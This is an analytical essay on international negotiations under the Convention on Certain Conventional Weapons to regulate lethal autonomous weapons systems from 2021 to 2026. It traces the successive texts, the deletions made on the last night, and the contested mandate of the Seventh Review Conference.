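The Sixth Review Conference opened on 13 December, five days after the last session. Campaigners had treated it as the deadline for a negotiating mandate. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules. The conference gave the group ten more days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols". That reference allowed supporters of a treaty to submit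 draft protocols, but it did not oblige anyone to negotiate them.

### The 2022 principles and good practices

In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States revived the idea of a non-binding compilation in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. They reprinted all eleven principles in the preamble and cited the earlier GGE text from which many of the later paragraphs came. They presented the paper as a fuller version of what states had already accepted.

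The paper did contain new material. The six governments singled out weapons whose operator, before activation, "does not identify a specific target", which exactly describes the hypothetical munition. They also proposed four rules for designers. Two apply familiar IHL rules at the design stage by prohibiting the design of weapons to attack civilians and of weapons whose harm to civilians would always be excessive. The other two, which concern autonomy more directly, require that a human command remain responsible for attacks that rely on autonomous functions, and that developers make a weapon's effects as predictable and controllable as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances. A designer who could not tell which vehicles would match the munition's profile would have trouble meeting this last rule.

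The six governments followed the rules with good practices, twelve of them on human–machine interaction alone, such as realistic testing, training and the investigation of incidents. Several closely follow the American commentary of 2020. To prevent unintended engagements, the governments suggested limits on the types of target and on the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of an operation, along with measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Principle (c) lacked these limits, but the text presents them only as measures that states "can" take, so a force that sent the munition out with no timer would not break any commitment. Governments would carry out the whole text "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily.

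Supporters of a treaty had rejected this kind of outcome before the six governments proposed it. In September 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) told the GGE that compilations of existing law and of best practices in legal reviews were "not the answer" and would be premature. Several states had also argued that a binding instrument was better than a set of best practices. The 2022 text shows why they objected. It calls for responsible command but not for "human control", and it does not rule out targeting people, which at least 13 states had opposed in 2020. Opponents of a treaty could also have presented it as a finished product. However, the proposal was much more detailed than anything the GGE had agreed, and it had some prospect of consensus, which a treaty did not.

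Supporters of a treaty proposed their own texts. Ten states, including Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala, submitted the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), and eleven submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol to the CCW.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

None of these proposals won consensus in 2022. GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the competing options and then gives three sentences of legal substance: a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, states must comply with IHL, and so must the people who plan and conduct attacks. The first sentence is almost word for word a conclusion the United States proposed in 2020. The conclusions do not mention human–machine interaction. The group asked for another year to "intensify" its work, and the High Contracting Parties agreed.

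The Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico chaired the talks in both years. On the last day of the 2023 session, Russia insisted that observer states, international organisations and civil society leave the room, and the remaining delegations finished in the early hours of 20 May. The main conclusion was that states must not use a weapon of this kind if it is "incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL (quoted in Moyes, 2023, *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*).

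The eleven principles contain no such prohibition, since (e) only requires states to check a weapon's legality. But the GGE's 2019 report had already included a broader version, which also ruled out weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) dismisses the new sentence as a tautology, and it is close to one. It also prohibits very little. It would not cover the hypothetical munition, for the same reason that the munition would probably pass a legal review.

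The group went further on limits, concluding that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and that they should train its operators. The 2019 principles set no such limits. The list closely matches the six governments' proposal, with "can" changed to "should". A government planning to launch the hypothetical munition would now have to consider whether to narrow the search. It would still decide for itself when a limit is necessary and how tight to make it, and Moyes criticised the conclusion for this.

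The ICRC considered these limits important but regretted the omission of a requirement in Damico's draft that weapons be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Most delegations had supported the requirement, but it was dropped on the final night. The ICRC wanted states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, including those that learn new targets during use, as well as weapons that target people.

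The High Contracting Parties met from 15 to 17 November 2023 but could not agree to confirm their rules of procedure. Russia rejected each of the chair's proposals on the first day, and delegations discussed the GGE's next mandate behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. The parties did agree on a mandate, which, in the United Nations' record of the decision, instructs the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

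The group's task was now to produce the contents of an instrument, instead of the recommendations, options or measures required under earlier mandates. Supporters of a treaty could treat this as preparation for a protocol. Opponents could accept it because an "instrument" may also be a political declaration, and because any state could still block the result. The High Contracting Parties gave the group ten days of meetings a year and told it to finish its work, preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference.

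## From the principles to a longer agreed text, 2024 to 2026

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the GGE throughout the new mandate, which included thirty days of formal meetings over three years. At the second session of 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft of the elements he had assembled from states' proposals and the group's earlier work. He kept revising it between sessions.

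The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that two subjects received particular attention in 2025. One was how to characterise LAWS, including whether to keep the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, pointing out that it is in the group's title and mandate. The other was the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the two terms that states had disputed in 2018 and 2019 and made the amount of each depend on the circumstances.

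On 5 September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 states, which called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said the states were ready to begin. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states supported that position a year later. Automated Decision Research belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so the count comes from an interested party.

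### The version of 18 December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Its five parts characterise LAWS, restate the applicable law, set out prohibitions and requirements for human control, list precautions for a weapon's life cycle, and deal with accountability.

Most of the prohibitions repeat general IHL. The most useful addition is that states may not use LAWS, even lawful ones, whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". Under the text, states also may not make, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, though they may keep or acquire a minimum number of these for training and for developing countermeasures.

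The text describes human judgement and control as "needed" for lawful use, and says that states "should" ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
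- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, though in practice it finished overnight. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, in den Bosch suspended the formal meeting, asked delegations to "stop the clock" and called them back for half past seven that evening. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that 128 states were part of the consensus.

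Earlier in the year, in den Bosch had considered attaching the elements as an annex, as the group did with the principles in 2019. He placed them in the report's conclusions instead.

Paragraph 25 characterises LAWS as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". States had argued over a definition since 2014, and this is the first that all of them accepted. It is only a working characterisation, and a sub-paragraph leaves it open to change.

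Before the adoption, in den Bosch put several understandings on the record. Systems are classified by what they can do. The group had considered proposals to classify them by purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A weapon that can kill therefore remains in the category even when a force uses it only to destroy equipment. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system is still a LAWS.

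*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that the characterisation is too loose. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A launcher would count, but a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, components "operating together", could include any sensor or computer in a network that may pass data to a weapon, and states might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. In den Bosch told the group that the new words conveyed the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Governments that want a narrow reading may use his explanation as a guide, but the text does not require that reading.

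The best guide to the rest of the elements is in den Bosch's presentation the following week to the preparatory committee for the review conference, in the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to this summary, the elements affirm that IHL applies, prohibit some LAWS and regulate others, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". They list measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The final elements cover responsibility and accountability.

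If the transcripts are accurate, the wording of the central requirement had changed from "human judgement and control" in the December version to "control and human judgment", the phrase that both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate used. "Human" now modifies only "judgment", the term the United States prefers. The order matters because the United States had insisted in 2019 on removing "human control" as a standalone phrase. Even so, the elements make control a condition of lawful use, which the 2019 principles did not.

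### The elements and the eleven principles

The December version does not cite the 2019 principles, though it repeats or expands most of them.

| 2019 principle | Counterpart in the rolling text of December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies fully | IHL "applies fully to the development and use of LAWS" | Repeated |
| (b) Human responsibility | Neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to machines | Repeated |
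| (c) Human–machine interaction | Human judgement and control, with a list of measures | More specific |
| (d) Accountability and chain of command | The same duty, plus investigation of incidents, training and understandable interfaces | More specific |
| (e) Legal review | The same review, repeated after modifications with a significant impact | More specific |
| (f) Security, terrorism, proliferation | Only the rule against transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Mostly dropped |
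| (g) Risk assessment | Realistic testing, and measures against biased data and automation bias | More specific |
| (h) Use in upholding the law | None | Dropped |
| (i) No anthropomorphizing | IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines" | Kept in substance |
| (j) Peaceful uses | None | Dropped |
| (k) The CCW as a framework | A bracketed reference to the convention's scope | Dropped |

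In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements covers the same subjects in the same order. It does not mention hacking, terrorism, the benefits in (h) or peaceful uses. Principles (j) and (k) were about the talks, so they had little place in an instrument. Leaving out (f), which covers hacking and terrorism, is harder to justify, because an enemy who feeds false signals to an autonomous weapon can turn it on civilians. The omission of (h) was a setback for the United States, which had promoted the idea since 2018.

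The elements resolve only part of the munition example. The munition is a LAWS even though the commander chose the radar profile, because the machine picks which vehicles to strike. Under the December version, the commander's state should limit the area and duration of the search and the number of strikes, but the text gives no figures. A timer that disables the warhead can replace a means of recall. The text does not prohibit changing the profile to that of a human body.

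The ICRC wanted to close this last gap. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft elements as a record of where states had converged. In a separate paper of 28 August on what a binding instrument should contain, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting all others to objects that are military objectives by nature. A missile launcher is a military objective by nature, but a farm lorry can become one only through its use. This rule would have required the munition's designer to choose a profile that no civilian vehicle matches.

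### The last week of drafting

The draft that in den Bosch circulated in July was revised again on 3 September, one day before the mandate's last meeting. Several delegations wanted it stricter. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability, which it saw as a foundation for "meaningful human control". The group had dropped these qualities on the final night in 2023, and the December 2025 version did not mention them either.

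Other delegations thought the draft requirements were too strict. One objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to a United Nations transcript, it argued that these words implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the notion of autonomy and cannot be put into practice. The objection has some merit, since a weapon that needs constant control would hardly fall within paragraph 25. But it does not apply to predictability or reliability, which a designer can test before launch.

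The final day's negotiations took place behind closed doors, but the Washington Post published an account of them on 26 September, based on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarise that account. Over roughly fifteen hours, American and Russian diplomats got the group to remove requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The two delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number in many others, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

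According to Human Rights Watch, as reported by IANS, the group also removed explainability, traceability and the references to design and development, and narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to IHL. The phrase used by In den Bosch, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is slightly wider than IHL but also leaves out the use of such weapons by police.

The deletion of ethics left the elements weaker on this point than the 2019 text, whose opening paragraph at least named "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for the group's work. Removing design and development also matters because, in the munition example, the designer decides how often a lorry will match the profile, and the commander can do little about it afterwards. The provision on reviewing targets is harder to assess without its exact wording. If it required a person to check each target,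 it would have ruled out the weapons that paragraph 25 describes, and the United States and Russia were always unlikely to accept it.

Neither government nor the United Nations answered the newspaper's requests for comment, so its account does not include the two delegations' reasons. Austria supported part of that account in the preparatory committee. Its delegate said, without naming anyone, that "a few delegations" had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute, that important paragraphs had been removed, and that the result was well below Austria's expectations. Austria still called the remaining text a solid basis and wanted a mandate to negotiate from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached the same conclusion three days after the adoption.

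Some governments also limited the text by stating how they read it. Türkiye said on 4 September that "must", in paragraphs including those on prohibitions and legal reviews, reflected only the obligations each state already had. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading paragraph 37, on legal reviews, does not extend the Protocol's duty to it. The December version had said that states "should" conduct such reviews. On Türkiye's reading, the change to "must" made little difference to states outside the Protocol, which it might otherwise have affected most. Türkiye added that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

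Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important for compliance with IHL, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. A government that takes this view can accept the requirement in the elements and define it as whatever its armed forces already do. The elements list measures that other states can ask about, so this position is harder to defend in public than it was under principle (c), although no state has agreed to let others judge its answers.

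In den Bosch defended the report as "a monumental result". He said that no delegation had obtained its preferred outcome and each felt it had made difficult concessions, but that consensus requires accommodation and the work would continue. He placed much of the value in the understanding that delegations had built over three years. His defence is fair in that any objection would have left the group with a chair's summary, as in 2021. But it does not show that the last deletions were needed for agreement, which depends on whether the United States or Russia would have blocked the report without them.

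The report recommended that the review conference consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group would continue. The quoted phrase repeats the formula that had accompanied the principles since 2018.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Magnus Løvold campaigns for new law, and some of the details come from conversations in the corridors.

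Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and the protocol with an "instrument or instruments". Repeating a dispute from 2020, they also disagreed about whether the new text should create rules or mainly clarify and codify existing law.

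On Friday afternoon, a compromise called a "framework protocol" appeared. Nobody could explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both expressions had been removed.

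On 21 November, states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal form open.

The verb "elaborate" does not exclude a treaty. Russia itself had sponsored the 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime. Still, Løvold treats the change of verb as a defeat, and Russia fought so hard for it that it evidently thought the change mattered. The change of noun from "protocol" to "instrument" was a more important loss, because an instrument, unlike a protocol, need not be binding. Without the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, the mandate also does not require the instrument to forbid anything.

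### Votes in the General Assembly

Unlike the Convention's members, who decide by consensus, the UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. It adopted its first resolution on LAWS on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York in 2025. On 6 November 2025, 156 states supported a third text in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and five opposed it. Russia voted against all three, and the United States voted against the third.

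The United States also changed its vote in 2025 on a related resolution about military uses of AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. This time it voted no with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

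These resolutions are not binding, and states that voted for more talks have not committed to joining a treaty. The votes do show that the position of Russia and the United States in Geneva has little support elsewhere, and that it has influence mainly because decisions there require consensus.

### Progress or failure

Before the conference, the United Kingdom had asked for a mandate that built on the September report, had broad support and preserved the consensus. China wanted one that was "mutually acceptable". The outcome counts as progress by those standards. The group's task has moved from formulating elements of an instrument in 2023 to producing the instrument now. Every military power in the convention has accepted that step, and none has left the talks.

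Austria had said in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve anything. Campaigners criticised the result for similar reasons. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay put civilians at risk, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called the result "an empty agreement". Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW.

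The argument that the process has failed is stronger on law, because after three years of drafting no state has accepted a new obligation or even committed to negotiate one. The argument that it has made progress depends on what the group does with the September text. If the group starts from the elements and restores the material deleted on the last night, the undecided legal form will matter less, since states could still turn a detailed text into a protocol. Russia and the United States can block both the restoration and a protocol.
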